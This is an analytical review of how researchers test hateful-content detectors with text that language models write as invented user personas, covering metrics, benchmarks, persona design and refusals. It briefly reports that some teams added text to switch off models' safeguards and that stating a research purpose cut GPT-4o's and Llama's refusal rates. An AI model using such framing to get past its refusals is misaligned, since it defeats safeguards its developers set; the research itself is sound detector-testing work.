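# Testing harmful-content detectors with text written by simulated users

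## Harmful-content detectors and the test sets used to judge them

Harmful-content detectors are programs that pick out hateful, abusive or disruptive text on sites where people post far more than moderators could read. For each text, a detector outputs either a label, harmful or not, or the probability that the text is harmful. Researchers have mostly tested detectors on static benchmarks, which are fixed, published sets of texts labelled by people. A newer approach is to have a language model write the test texts. In the latest form of this approach, the prompt describes an invented user, or persona, and the model writes as that user.

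Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, give an example from a Reddit thread about why K-pop stars have such similar Instagram usernames. The prompt describes a 34-year-old toy collector with a passion for 1990s pop culture and calls for a comment that slips in a provocative subject. The model's comment suggests that the stars want usernames as special as their plastic surgery. It contains no slur, threat or swear word. Four well-known detectors flagged, on average, 13.5% of the comments that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote to such instructions. Whether that counts as failure depends on what each detector is for and how its performance is measured.

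### What goes in and what comes out

Most detectors return a score, and whoever runs the detector picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a typical detector, which takes a text or image and returns one overall flag, plus a separate flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm.

Many detectors are trained classifiers. Their makers label thousands of examples according to a policy and fit a model to the labels. The model is never given the policy, as OpenAI points out in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), so it can only approximate the policy from what the texts labelled unsafe have in common. If the policy changes, the makers have to retrain the model, but classifiers are fast and cheap to run. They also inherit the definitions behind their labels. The makers of Detoxify, a popular open-source classifier,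 trained it on comments released by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it inherited Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

Hosted moderation services may well use a trained classifier, but the model runs on its owner's computers and users send it text over the internet. The best known is Jigsaw's Perspective API, free since 2017, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The owner of a hosted service can change the model without telling anyone. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

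A third kind of detector is a language model that takes a written policy together with the text. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes how ShieldGemma, a safety model built on Google's Gemma 2, compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether the text breaks the policy. The cut-off is a probability of 0.5. Rewriting the policy changes the detector without retraining. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than its own model of this type, and that reasoning from a policy takes time and computing power. In some areas it therefore uses small classifiers to select the content that the larger model reviews.

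### Keeping score

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments, of which 100 are harmful. A detector flags 80 of the harmful comments and 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall) | share of harmful comments flagged | 80 / 100 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | share of harmless comments flagged | 45 / 900 | 0.05 |
| Precision | share of flags that are right | 80 / 125 | 0.64 |
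| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) | 0.71 |

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be 0.935 here, but a detector that never flagged anything would get 0.90. F1 gives no credit to a detector that never flags anything, but it depends on the make-up of the test set. If the same detector had the same detection rate and false positive rate on a set that is half harmful, precision would rise to 0.94 and F1 to 0.86. Real test sets differ by more than that. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) compares datasets in which the share of texts labelled hateful runs from 5% to 100%. A set with only harmful texts gives a detection rate but no false positive rate, so a detector that flagged everything would score perfectly on it.

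Some papers report macro F1, the average of the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for harmless ones. Macro F1 for the forum above is 0.84, so it matters whether a paper reports macro F1 or the F1 for harmful texts alone.

The threshold also matters, because lowering it raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Lee and colleagues flagged everything scoring above 0.2, where 0.5 is more usual, so a high threshold does not explain the low detection rate on their comments. Hartmann and colleagues complain that users of Perspective chose thresholds such as 0.7 ad hoc and often left them out of their papers. They add that a Perspective score measures neither how severe a comment is nor how many readers would object to it. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) avoids choosing a threshold by summarising precision across all of them. On that measure,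 where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's model scores 0.79 for hate and 0.83 for harassment.

### What counts as harmful

Hate speech has the narrowest definition of the terms in use. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both follow the United Nations in defining it as attacking or demeaning people because of who they are, for instance their religion, ethnicity or gender. Harassment doesn't have to target people on those grounds. OpenAI's scheme, for example, counts hateful remarks about chess players as harassment rather than hate. The policy reproduced in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) similarly separates demeaning attacks on protected groups from other insults and profanity, which it classes as merely offensive.

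Jigsaw defines toxicity loosely, as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion, which includes a lot of ordinary bad temper. Trolling depends more on how a comment affects the conversation. Lee and colleagues use six trolling strategies, which are aggression, shocking, endangering, antipathy, hypocriticism and digression, and a person could use several of them politely. They also count misleading other participants as harm, along with changing the subject so persistently that nobody can have a proper discussion.

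These differences affect the results. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's toxicity score, at the best possible threshold, reached an F1 of only 0.33 against human judgements of political incivility. Much of that disagreement may arise because the score was not built to measure incivility. The K-pop comment raises the same difficulty. It is harmful under Lee and colleagues' definition, but it is debatable whether it is hate speech. It plays on a stereotype about Koreans and plastic surgery, but it targets a set of celebrities, so a hate-speech detector that does not flag it has arguably made no mistake.

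### Static benchmarks and the case against them

To make a static benchmark, researchers usually collect posts from a platform, have people label them, and publish the result. Because hate is rare in ordinary traffic, many teams search by keyword, which biases the set towards posts containing those keywords. Other teams ask experts to write the examples. A major advantage of a static benchmark is that every detector is tested on the same texts. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) notes that F1 on one Twitter dataset rose from 0.74 in 2016 to 0.93 two years later. It is much less clear how far such gains carry over to other text.

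Lee and colleagues argue that static benchmarks are costly to update, cover too little, and may have leaked into newer models' training data. Some of these criticisms are better supported than others.

The cost of producing a benchmark by hand is easy to document. Vidgen and colleagues employed 20 annotators over four months, at £16 an hour, to produce 41,255 entries, and expert reviewers settled the disputed ones. Having a machine write the texts removes only part of this expense. When Shen and colleagues did this, three of them still labelled 11,016 outputs by hand. There is less evidence on how quickly a benchmark becomes outdated. Hartmann and colleagues accept that changes in slurs and coded language are a good reason to retrain a detector, but they don't quantify the effect.

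The best-supported criticism of these test sets is that their coverage is narrow. Zhang and colleagues examined HateXplain, a widely used set of posts from Twitter and Gab, and found that the three most frequent target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled instances and the ten least frequent for 2.7%. A detector could fail on all ten of those groups with little effect on its overall score. On a set with much more even coverage, Meta's safety model Llama Guard 3 did perform unevenly, with an F1 of 92.8% for text about Christians and 63.5% for text about straight people.

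Zhang and colleagues also show that detectors' scores vary widely between benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 scores 85.3% on the set built by Shen and colleagues but 55.5% on Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. This gap is weaker evidence of narrow coverage than it looks. Measuring Hate Speech grades severity on a continuous scale, so a tester has to choose a cutoff for what counts as hateful, and the share of hateful text also differs between sets. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) adds that labels are inconsistent across hate-speech datasets, so some of the variation probably comes from different definitions of hate.

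Leakage is the complaint with the least evidence. If a model's training data included the benchmark, a high score might reflect little more than memorization. This is a known problem for benchmarks in general, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) gathers findings of heavy overlap, up to 91.8% in a study of popular multilingual benchmarks. For harmful-content benchmarks the evidence is circumstantial. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, estimate that Dolma, an open collection of training text, probably includes hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech. So language models do train on hateful text, but this doesn't show that they train on labelled test items. *From Specialization to Generalization* stresses the difference between leaked texts and texts leaked with their labels, and notes that outsiders can hardly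 measure either in a closed model. OpenAI discloses that it trained and tested its moderation model on public as well as private data, which makes some overlap possible.

Lee and colleagues suggest leakage as one possible reason why detectors do better on old benchmarks than on their new comments, but they did not test for it. The new comments also differ from the old ones in subject, style and authorship, and any of these could explain the gap.

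### From human tricksters to language models

Vidgen and colleagues tried to avoid relying on a fixed test set by having people write against a live detector. They trained a classifier on eleven existing datasets, then asked annotators to write entries it would get wrong, either hateful ones it would pass or harmless ones it would flag. After each round, they retrained the classifier on the new entries. It misclassified 54.7% of entries in the first round and 27.7% in the fourth, even though the annotators had become more skilled by then. Across the rounds in which the team recorded the type of hate, the classifier misclassified 46.4% of entries expressing implicit or subtle abuse and 18.2% of threats.

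Some annotators also kept reusing one sentence pattern, a group's name followed by an insult, and changed only the group. The classifier learned such patterns so easily that the team banned them.

Hartvigsen and colleagues handed the writing to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. For each of 13 minority groups they gathered example sentences, taking the hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit and the harmless ones largely from blogs and news articles. They then showed GPT-3 a batch of examples and kept the similar sentence that it wrote next. This gave them 274,186 statements, about half of them hateful, and 98.2% of the total contained no slurs or profanity. For 14,174 statements they also set a detector against the generator. As the sentence grew, their program ranked the possible next words by

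0.5 × log *p*(word, according to GPT-3) + 0.5 × log *p*(wrong label, according to the detector).

After hateful examples, the wrong label is "harmless", so the search favoured wording that was fluent and that the detector rated as innocent.

Because ToxiGen is so large, most of its labels are assumptions. A statement is labelled hateful if the examples in its prompt were hateful. Human annotators checked a subset and agreed with 94.5% of the toxic labels in it. The statements are short, about 90 characters on average, and have no surrounding conversation.

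Later models could write such text on request, though they sometimes refused. Shen and colleagues sent six simple prompts about each of 34 identity groups to six models, sometimes adding text designed to switch off the models' safeguards. They discarded 3,178 of the 11,016 outputs, which they describe as mostly refusals, and ran eight detectors on the rest. Macro F1 ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. The detectors generally did better on this text than on posts by real people; Perspective, for example, scored 0.82 on the synthetic text and 0.68 on the human posts. Machine authorship evidently does not make hate hard to detect. GPT-4, the newest generator in the study, was the main exception. Perspective's score on its text fell to 0.62, partly because the text contained a lot of swearing even when it was complimentary.

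Lee and colleagues say that plain prompting produces stereotyped, simplistic and repetitive text, and Zhang and colleagues call GPT-4's share of the Shen dataset coherent but often formulaic. If they are right, these test sets are less varied than their size suggests, since a thousand variants of one insult mostly measure how a detector handles that insult. Vidgen's human annotators had the same problem when left to themselves, but a ban on templates was enough to address it among twenty supervised people. For language models, Lee's and Zhang's teams both propose personas, so that the supposed speaker changes from one text to the next.

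## Building the simulated users

Researchers building a simulated user must decide where the persona's description comes from, and whether to include harmful intent in the persona or give it as a separate instruction. These choices have changed a good deal since 2024.

### Traits from a grid

The early form of the method describes a person by demographic traits. In *Socio-Culturally Aware Evaluation Framework for LLM-Based Content Moderation*, Kumar, Kholkar and colleagues (2024) list possible values for nine traits: age (four groups), religion (eight), profession (17), country of origin (13), gender, race, sexual orientation, immigrant status, and political or social views. Choosing one value for each trait gives about 2.8 million possible combinations. For hate speech, the team used 19 personas, each a short paragraph addressed to the model. One is a 73-year-old white doctor from Texas,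 a conservative Baptist who has been married for 40 years. Another is a lesbian activist and journalist in Egypt who uses a wheelchair because of an injury in the 2011 revolution.

None of the 19 persona descriptions suggests that the person hates anyone. The hostility comes from a separate set of 600 hateful statements, which the team took from 60,000 that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, had already written without personas. The team combined each statement with all 19 personas, and the model then wrote social media posts in which the persona agreed or disagreed with the statement. One persona is a 29-year-old cashier in Singapore, born in China and raised in a Taoist family. In a post agreeing with a complaint about scholarships for students of colour, she attacks pangender students for wanting special treatment. Her description gives no reason for her to hold either view.

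Kumar and colleagues say they selected the personas at random, with a focus on marginalised groups, but the set does not look random. All 17 professions and all 13 countries in the grid appear among 19 people, which would almost never happen by chance. The grid more likely summarises personas that somebody had already written.

Kumar and colleagues treat differences between personas as effects of a trait. They report that Baptist personas are more prone to hateful content and that Taoist ones oppose it. But the set has two Baptists, both conservative American men, and one Taoist, so religion may have had little to do with the difference. They call for more personas in future work to reflect the range of real users. This would help separate the effects of the traits, but a list of traits still doesn't describe how a person behaves in an argument.

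### Separating who from how

Lee and colleagues build a persona from two parts. The intrinsic aspects describe who the user is, including background, interests and habits. The extrinsic aspects describe how the user does harm in a particular exchange.

GPT-4o writes the intrinsic part. In the paper's notation,

a_in = M(th, u, s_top, s_recent),

where M is the model and th is a Reddit thread that serves as a seed. The user type u is newcomer, regular user or longtime user. The last two inputs are the names of forums that the user visits most and has visited recently, which the team's program draws at random from a list of 30,472. The prompt tells GPT-4o that it has used Reddit for nearly 20 years and is an expert at predicting user profiles, and it asks for as much detail as possible.

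The output, a_in, is a structured profile with a username, account age, bio, broad interests, areas of knowledge and usual comment length. One profile belongs to "PixelPioneer", a 27-year-old freelance graphic designer from Toronto who plays role-playing games, is usually online late in the evening and writes one or two sentences at a time. Lee and colleagues made 1,000 profiles for each user type, 3,000 in all. Newcomers more often favour general forums, while established users more often favour specialised ones.

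The extrinsic part has three components:

a_ex = (h, d, e).

Here h is the name of a harmful strategy, d is a description of it, and e is a set of example comments with the threads they appeared in. For the strategy "shocking", the description is that the user exploits sensitive topics to provoke an emotional reaction. In one of the examples, a commenter on a forum for drug-cartel videos asks for a game in which a cartel fights ISIS or the Taliban.

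Lee and colleagues took their six trolling strategies from their own earlier dataset. For separate tests, they replaced these with four categories from a collection of abusive Reddit comments: profanity aimed at nobody, derogatory remarks aimed at somebody, hate speech with a specific target, and hate speech without one.

To produce a comment, the program randomly picks a profile and a strategy and puts both into the generator's prompt along with a thread. In the thread about K-pop usernames, the profiles supplied the subject matter of the comments and the strategies made them provocative. The toy collector was paired with "antipathy", which produced the remark about plastic surgery. A military history enthusiast from the American Midwest was paired with "shocking", and the model compared the usernames to those of North Korean hackers.

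Keeping the profiles and strategies separate lets a team with a different definition of harm replace only the strategies, as Lee and colleagues did when they moved from trolling to abuse. It also let them produce harmless comments from the same pool of invented people, by instructing some profiles to be helpful and non-toxic. Kumar's personas can write harmless posts too, but only by disagreeing with a hateful one. The main limitation, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge, is that somebody has to write the list of strategies beforehand, so it won't include tactics that trolls invent later.

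### What random pairing gains and loses

Lee and colleagues pair profiles with strategies at random because they want scenarios involving users with uncommon backgrounds or unusual ways of interacting. The 3,000 profiles and six strategies make 18,000 possible pairs. Each generator wrote 3,000 comments, so a single run covers at most a sixth of the pairs.

A language model that fills in a whole persona tends to fall back on stereotypes, and drawing some traits at random prevents this for those traits. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a bank of 743,010 personas for a different purpose, to simulate people who use chatbots. At first, their Swiss personas tended to be watchmakers or software engineers, and those from Eastern Europe and Asia worked in agriculture too often. They fixed this by drawing the occupation from a list of 575, independently of the region.

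Lee's design draws forum names and strategies at random, but GPT-4o still chooses the age, job and home town. Of the four profiles that the paper prints at length, two belong to graphic designers in their late twenties and a third to a 29-year-old IT consultant. Four profiles are weak evidence, but they fit an earlier finding. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) found that simply asking a model for diverse personas usually produces a population clustered around stereotypical responses. Lee could easily have drawn a random job and age for each profile as well.

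With random pairing, nobody knows which combinations occur in real life. One of Lee's profiles describes a yacht captain from San Diego whose most-visited forums concern a flight simulator, a cryptocurrency and anorexia. Such a person could exist, but the oddity may carry over into the comments, and a detector could then miss a comment partly because hardly anyone would write it. Judging how closely the simulated comments resemble real ones requires separate evidence about the comments themselves. Doan and colleagues limited the randomness by matching each persona's skill with technology to the occupation and having another model check every persona for coherence and plausibility.

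Random pairing also fixes the mix of strategies, and the average detection rate depends on that mix. Suppose a detector catches 60% of openly aggressive comments and 10% of comments that derail a discussion. It would catch 35% overall in a test that uses the two strategies equally often, but 50% on a forum where four in five harmful comments are aggressive and the rest derail discussions.

Other researchers, by contrast, copy the trait frequencies of a real population. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a sampler built on census data, which draws age, gender, education, occupation, income and other traits together so that combinations appear as often as they do in the population. A language model then fills in the details. This method would make the lives in Lee's profiles more believable, but it couldn't be used to decide which strategy to attach to which profile,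 because census data doesn't cover how people troll.

The missing link matters more if identity and conduct are closely related. Lee and colleagues rely on research suggesting that people keep a stable identity and adapt their behaviour to the situation. If that is right, pairing the two at random distorts little. Zhang and colleagues start from the nearly opposite observation that a substantial portion of hate speech comes from users who repeatedly express hateful views. Both could be true, since trolling and hate speech are different. But Lee and colleagues use random pairing for both changing the subject and targeted hate, and it is easier to defend for the former.

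### Personas inferred from hateful posts

Zhang and colleagues based most of their personas on people who have posted hate. They started with an existing collection of posts made between June 2016 and November 2019 on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. The collection included Perspective scores for how strongly each post attacks an identity. The team kept posts that scored above 0.7 and were longer than 500 characters, then asked GPT-4o to describe the persona who would write each one, which produced 305,616 descriptions. The generators later received only the descriptions.

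One of the posts complains at length that the male lead of a television series, apparently *The Walking Dead*, keeps giving way to women. GPT-4o used the post to describe a disgruntled viewer who has strong opinions about traditional gender roles, tends to exaggerate and is annoyed by holes in the plot. The description gives no age, job or home town, and consists almost entirely of attitudes and a manner of speaking. Kumar's personas are nearly the opposite, with full biographies but no grievances. Here the simulated user's character and way of doing harm come from the same post, so no one has to guess which kind of user would do which kind of harm.

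Zhang and colleagues kept only posts that Perspective scored highly, so they selected people whose hostility an existing detector already recognises. This filter would have removed most people who express the same prejudice politely, in code or briefly. That makes the sample less useful for testing detectors, because they are weakest at recognising subtle hate.

The method also doesn't quite match its rationale. Zhang and colleagues want simulated users with persistent hateful habits, but they base each persona on a single post, which isn't enough to tell whether the person who wrote it was regularly hateful. A frequent poster could also be the source of dozens of personas.

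To check the descriptions, Zhang and colleagues had three people rate how faithfully the persona reflected the post in each of 400 pairs. The average rating was 4.2 out of 5, and 85.4% of the ratings were 4 or higher. The raters flagged 3.2% of the personas as stereotypical. These results show that GPT-4o summarised the posts accurately, but the raters could not tell whether a summary fitted the person who wrote the post.

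To broaden the pool, the team added 200,000 personas from PersonaHub, a large public collection of automatically generated personas with varied occupations and interests. These personas are not particularly hateful, and Zhang and colleagues hoped they would add more mainstream and coded forms of prejudice. When GPT-4o-mini wrote as the selected personas, judges labelled 21.3% of the text from 4chan personas as hateful, compared with 6.8% of the text from general ones. The 4chan rate is higher, as expected, but the levels are doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives a rate of 3.6% for all of GPT-4o-mini's text, and the overall rate should fall between the other two.

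### Choosing 2,285 personas from 457,473

Many of the 4chan personas were nearly the same because many posts on the board are alike. To find the near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues turned each persona's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge.

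The program goes through the personas in order and keeps one only if its similarity to every persona already kept is below 0.9. This removed 48,143 of the 305,616, or about 16%, and left 257,473. The result depends on the order, since the program keeps the first of two near-duplicates. The rule also catches only close copies, so a thousand descriptions of angry political commentators can all pass if each differs a little from the others.

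With the PersonaHub personas the pool came to 457,473, far too many to use, since the plan was to have eight models write about 34 identity groups as each persona. A random sample would contain a lot of those angry commentators and might miss the rarer types. Zhang and colleagues used farthest point sampling instead. It starts from a randomly chosen persona and keeps adding the one that is least like anything chosen so far:

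next persona = arg max over i not in S of [ min over j in S of (1 − e_i · e_j) ].

S is the set of personas chosen so far, and e_i is the embedding of persona i, scaled to length 1. The distance between personas i and j is 1 minus their cosine similarity, e_i · e_j. At each step, the program adds the persona outside S that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in S.

Take four personas, A, B, C and D, with these distances: AB 0.10, AC 0.50, AD 0.70, BC 0.45, BD 0.65 and CD 0.40. Suppose the program starts from A.

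| Already chosen | Distance to nearest chosen persona | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 0.10, C 0.50, D 0.70 | D |
| A, D | B 0.10, C 0.40 | C |

In the second row, C's distance is 0.40, measured from D because C is closer to D than to A. B comes last because it would add almost nothing to A. A pair as close as A and B can remain after the earlier removal of duplicates, partly because Zhang and colleagues used a different embedding model for each step.

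They ran the procedure separately on the two sources and took 1,285 personas from 4chan and 1,000 from PersonaHub, roughly one in 200 from each pool. They measured coverage by the fill distance, which is the largest distance from any persona in the pool to its nearest chosen persona. In the small example, choosing A and D gives a fill distance of 0.40, because C is that far from D. Choosing A and B would leave D 0.65 from its nearest chosen persona.

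For the real pool, farthest point sampling gave a fill distance of 0.686, compared with 0.781 for a random sample of the same size. The average distance between a chosen persona and its nearest chosen neighbour rose from 0.312 to 0.415, so the selection was also less repetitive. A more elaborate method that accounts for the pool's density did no better and took 1,370 seconds instead of 30.

The improvement is real but unsurprising, since the procedure targets almost exactly what the fill distance measures. A fill distance of 0.686 is also still large, because it means at least one persona in the pool has a similarity of only about 0.31 to its nearest representative. The fill distance only measures coverage of the pool, so it can't reveal a type of user who never posted on /pol/ and is missing from PersonaHub.

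Zhang and colleagues say that random sampling over-represents the dense regions of the pool, which is true if the aim is to cover every type once. But random sampling is better for reproducing the traffic on the board, because the dense regions are those where many posts came from similar people. Farthest point sampling, by design, ignores how common each type is.

### Which population the personas represent

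In *Whose Personae?* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models. They found that 43% of the studies targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and 65% did not explicitly discuss whether their personas were representative. About half mentioned no demographic attributes in the main text. Among the rest, gender and age were the most common attributes, while only five studies mentioned disability and three mentioned sexual orientation. The reviewers recommend that researchers first specify the task and population, then choose attributes to suit them and base the personas on data about real people where possible.

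The three harmful-content studies do only moderately well by this standard. Kumar and colleagues include disabled, gay and bisexual people, which most persona studies do not, but they don't say what population their 19 personas are meant to represent. The benefit of focusing on marginalised groups is also unclear, because the personas are the speakers and hate speech tests mostly need variety in the targets. It may help with posts that disagree with hate, where a detector could wrongly flag someone defending their own group. Lee and colleagues clearly intend to simulate Reddit users, but they assemble them from random forum names. Zhang and colleagues use real posts, but only from one notorious board, in a period that ended seven years ago, and from people whose posts passed the filter.

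Paglieri and colleagues prefer what they call support coverage, which means including the full range of possible people regardless of how common each kind is. They would say that a stress test does not need a representative sample. Failures often come from rare users with extreme behaviour, and a population that matches real frequencies will contain very few of them. A system can then look robust because the test included few of the cases that break it.

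Paglieri and colleagues also show how to aim for coverage more directly than Lee's or Zhang's team did. For a given setting, a language model names two or three dimensions on which people differ, such as budget and dietary preferences for customers of a food delivery app. The persona generator decides where each person falls on each dimension before writing the biography. Each persona then answers a questionnaire, and a search program keeps rewriting the generator's code to spread the answers more widely. The best versions beat all the alternatives on six measures of diversity, in settings that the search had not used. Paglieri and colleagues note that this covers only the chosen dimensions. For a test of harmful content, someone would still have to identify the right ones.

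Their argument is convincing as long as the aim is to find weaknesses. If a detector misses a hateful comment from an unusual but possible user, that is a weakness, and the user's rarity affects only how urgently it needs fixing. The simulated users need to be representative once someone uses the misses to estimate how often the detector would fail on a platform. Representativeness can also matter when comparing two detectors. If one is better at catching aggression and the other at catching digression, the mix of personas determines which scores higher.

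Paglieri and colleagues suggest that once a set of personas covers the full range, anyone can resample it to match a particular population. This is feasible for ordinary traits because there are real figures to match. *DeepPersona* (2025), for example, reports a way to write more detailed personas whose answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll, came 31.7% closer to those of real people. No comparable survey gives the frequencies for trolls and hate speakers. A platform could estimate some of these frequencies by having people label a random sample of its comments by strategy. It could then reweight the test results, provided that the tester reports a detection rate for each strategy and not just the average.

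## Generating the harmful text

Researchers give a persona and a task to a generator, the language model that writes the synthetic text. The task largely determines which kinds of harm can appear in the test. In the four main designs, the generator writes a reply in a real discussion, a post for or against a hateful statement, a monologue about a social group, or a whole group chat. Generators refuse some requests, so the finished test set can differ considerably from the planned one.

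### Four writing tasks

Lee and colleagues give the generator a real Reddit thread, with its forum name, title, opening post and some comments, and the simulated user replies to the last comment. In the paper's notation,

h = A_H(x),

where x is the thread, A_H is the generator with its persona, and h is the reply. In the K-pop thread, the last commenter rather likes the stars' similar usernames. The model writing as the military history enthusiast begins by expressing surprise at this preference and then brings in the North Korean hackers. The reply joins a conversation that real people started.

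The generators were GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and a Llama-based model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt to find out what each half of the persona contributes. Every prompt contained the thread and the instruction to write something harmful. One version added nothing else, one added the user profile, one added the strategy with its examples, and one added both. The version without a persona is an important control, since the comments might vary simply because the threads do.

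Kumar and colleagues use a single hateful statement in place of the thread, such as the claim that Asians should stay on their own continent. In the agreeing post, a persona calls Asian people liars and a threat to national security. In the disagreeing post, the same persona is sorry that somebody has such a negative view and mentions what Asian people contribute to medicine and other fields.

The disagreeing posts make this design useful for measuring false positives. They mention the same groups as the hateful posts and often the same opinions, so a detector that reacts to the topic alone will flag them. All 19 personas respond to the same 600 statements, which holds the subject constant but limits the set to 600 hateful ideas, however many posts it has.

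The statements and personas make 11,400 pairs, and the generator, GPT-4 Turbo, could have written an agreeing and a disagreeing post for each. The final set has only 8,671 agreeing posts and 6,752 disagreeing ones, and the gap is hard to explain. Kumar and colleagues had the same model refine the data afterwards, but they don't say how many posts this removed. Refusals probably aren't the main reason, because more of the disagreeing posts are missing, and a model is unlikely to refuse to write a post that disagrees with hate.

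Zhang and colleagues ask for a monologue of two or three sentences in which the persona expresses positive or negative views about one identity group. They combine 2,285 personas with 34 groups and both kinds of view, which gives 155,380 prompts, and send them all to each of eight generators. The disgruntled television viewer, one of the 4chan personas, accounts for 68 prompts per generator. The viewer's complaint was about female characters, so only a few of these prompts suit the persona. For the rest, the generator has to invent the viewer's opinions of groups such as Buddhists, refugees and people with hearing impairments.

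Prompting a model for positive and negative views of each group is artificial, but it avoids the uneven coverage of datasets such as HateXplain because every group gets the same number of prompts. The positive prompts also supply harmless text about the same groups. The prompt alone doesn't determine whether a text is harmful, though, since a model can write mild criticism when asked for a negative view and something patronising when asked for a positive one. Zhang and colleagues therefore had judges label every text.

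The fourth design comes from *SynBullying* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of invented cyberbullying conversations. A later paper, *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026), describes the procedure. The model writes a group chat among eleven fictional teenagers: one victim, two bullies, four supporters of the victim and four supporters of the bullies. These roles resemble Lee's strategies more than Lee's profiles because they specify how a participant behaves in the conflict.

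Each chat is based on one of four scenarios, which Kazemi and colleagues took from an earlier study in which teenagers acted them out. In one, a shy boy invites his classmates to his ballet performance. In another, a video of a shy student dancing awkwardly spreads online. Kazemi and colleagues analyse 40 chats generated by each of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and xAI's Grok-2. The chats average about 80 messages for Llama, 100 for Grok and 120 for GPT-4o. Given each whole conversation, GPT-4o then labelled every message in it as harmful or harmless.

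### Context and repeated exchanges

Only the group chats contain several synthetic turns, which are needed to show some kinds of harm. Researchers usually define cyberbullying by intent, repetition and an imbalance of power, and a single message can hardly show the last two. An ordinary question like "Are you dancing again today?" is cruel when it is the tenth message to the student in the video. A chat can also show a pile-on, in which no single message is particularly bad, and researchers can use it to test whether a detector wrongly flags victims who answer back angrily.

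The weakness of the group chats is that one model writes all the parts, so the bully never has to respond to another writer. Kazemi and colleagues found that the chats differ from real teenagers' chats in several ways. The set also covers very few subjects because it has only four scenarios.

Lee's design has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The surrounding conversation is real and covers many subjects, but the simulated user posts only one comment and nobody replies. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters because their definition of harm includes persistently changing the subject, and a single comment can't do that. Moderators of a real forum might well tolerate the first digression and act on the fifth, so a detector that allows a single off-topic comment may be doing what its owner wants.

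The detectors in Lee's test also seem to have received less context than the generator, which was given the thread and the comment it was answering. The detectors' input format has fields for the forum, the title, the opening post and the new comment, but none for the comment being answered. This may not matter for a digression, since the title and the post are enough to establish the subject. It matters more for a reply that is offensive only in response to a particular comment. In the K-pop example, the detector's input would show that a user is surprised by a preference, but not whose preference it is.

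Kumar's posts and Zhang's monologues come without any surrounding conversation. Some of Kumar's disagreeing posts address a person whose statement is missing, so a detector has to infer what they object to. Zhang's monologues have no addressee, so they can express contempt for a group but are poorly suited to threatening or harassing a particular person. Zhang and colleagues note that their data does not cover conversational settings.

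Single-text designs are still useful because they are realistic for the many platforms that run detectors on one comment at a time. But a low score on Lee's comments could mean that a detector is bad at using context, that it never received the relevant context, or that one comment doesn't contain enough information.

### Refusals as a filter

Safety training makes commercial models and many open ones decline some requests for hateful text. Some requests are much more likely to be declined than others, so refusals change what the test set contains as well as making it smaller.

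Suppose a generator receives 100 requests for openly abusive comments and 100 for subtly abusive ones. It refuses 90 of the requests for open abuse and 20 of those for subtle abuse, which leaves 10 openly abusive comments and 80 subtle ones. A detector that catches 90% of open abuse and 30% of subtle abuse would have caught 60% of the 200 comments requested, but it catches only 37% of the 90 the generator wrote.

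The numbers in this example are invented, but Lee and colleagues did find that refusals depend on the kind of harm. The models refused substantially more often when the team replaced the trolling strategies with the categories of abuse. With those categories, GPT-4o refused every request when the prompt didn't state the research purpose and 43.5% when it did. Stating the purpose lowered Llama's refusal rate from 49.7% to 17.3% and the DeepSeek model's from 11.3% to 8.5%.

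Lee and colleagues acknowledge that safety training may have kept overtly aggressive text out of their data. They chose not to use uncensored models because they wanted harmful comments that are hard to detect. This is a reasonable choice for a stress test, but it means the data probably lacks some of the comments that detectors would have caught most easily.

Refusals also depend on the group targeted. In Zhang and colleagues' data, each identity group was the subject of 36,560 prompts across the eight generators. The models gave usable answers to 71% of the prompts about men and 56% of those about Jews. For their training set, the team drew up to 1,000 hateful texts and as many harmless ones for each group. This evens out the numbers, but the texts that the models refused to write are still missing.

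Two versions of a prompt are hard to compare if the model refuses one more often than the other. In Lee's abuse setting, GPT-4o's comments without a persona contain only 152 different words, and the ratio of different words to all words is 0.367, which implies about 410 words of text, enough for perhaps twenty comments. With personas, the same calculation gives about 38,000 words. Lee and colleagues describe the version without personas as prone to refusal, and we learn little else from comparing the variety of the two sets.

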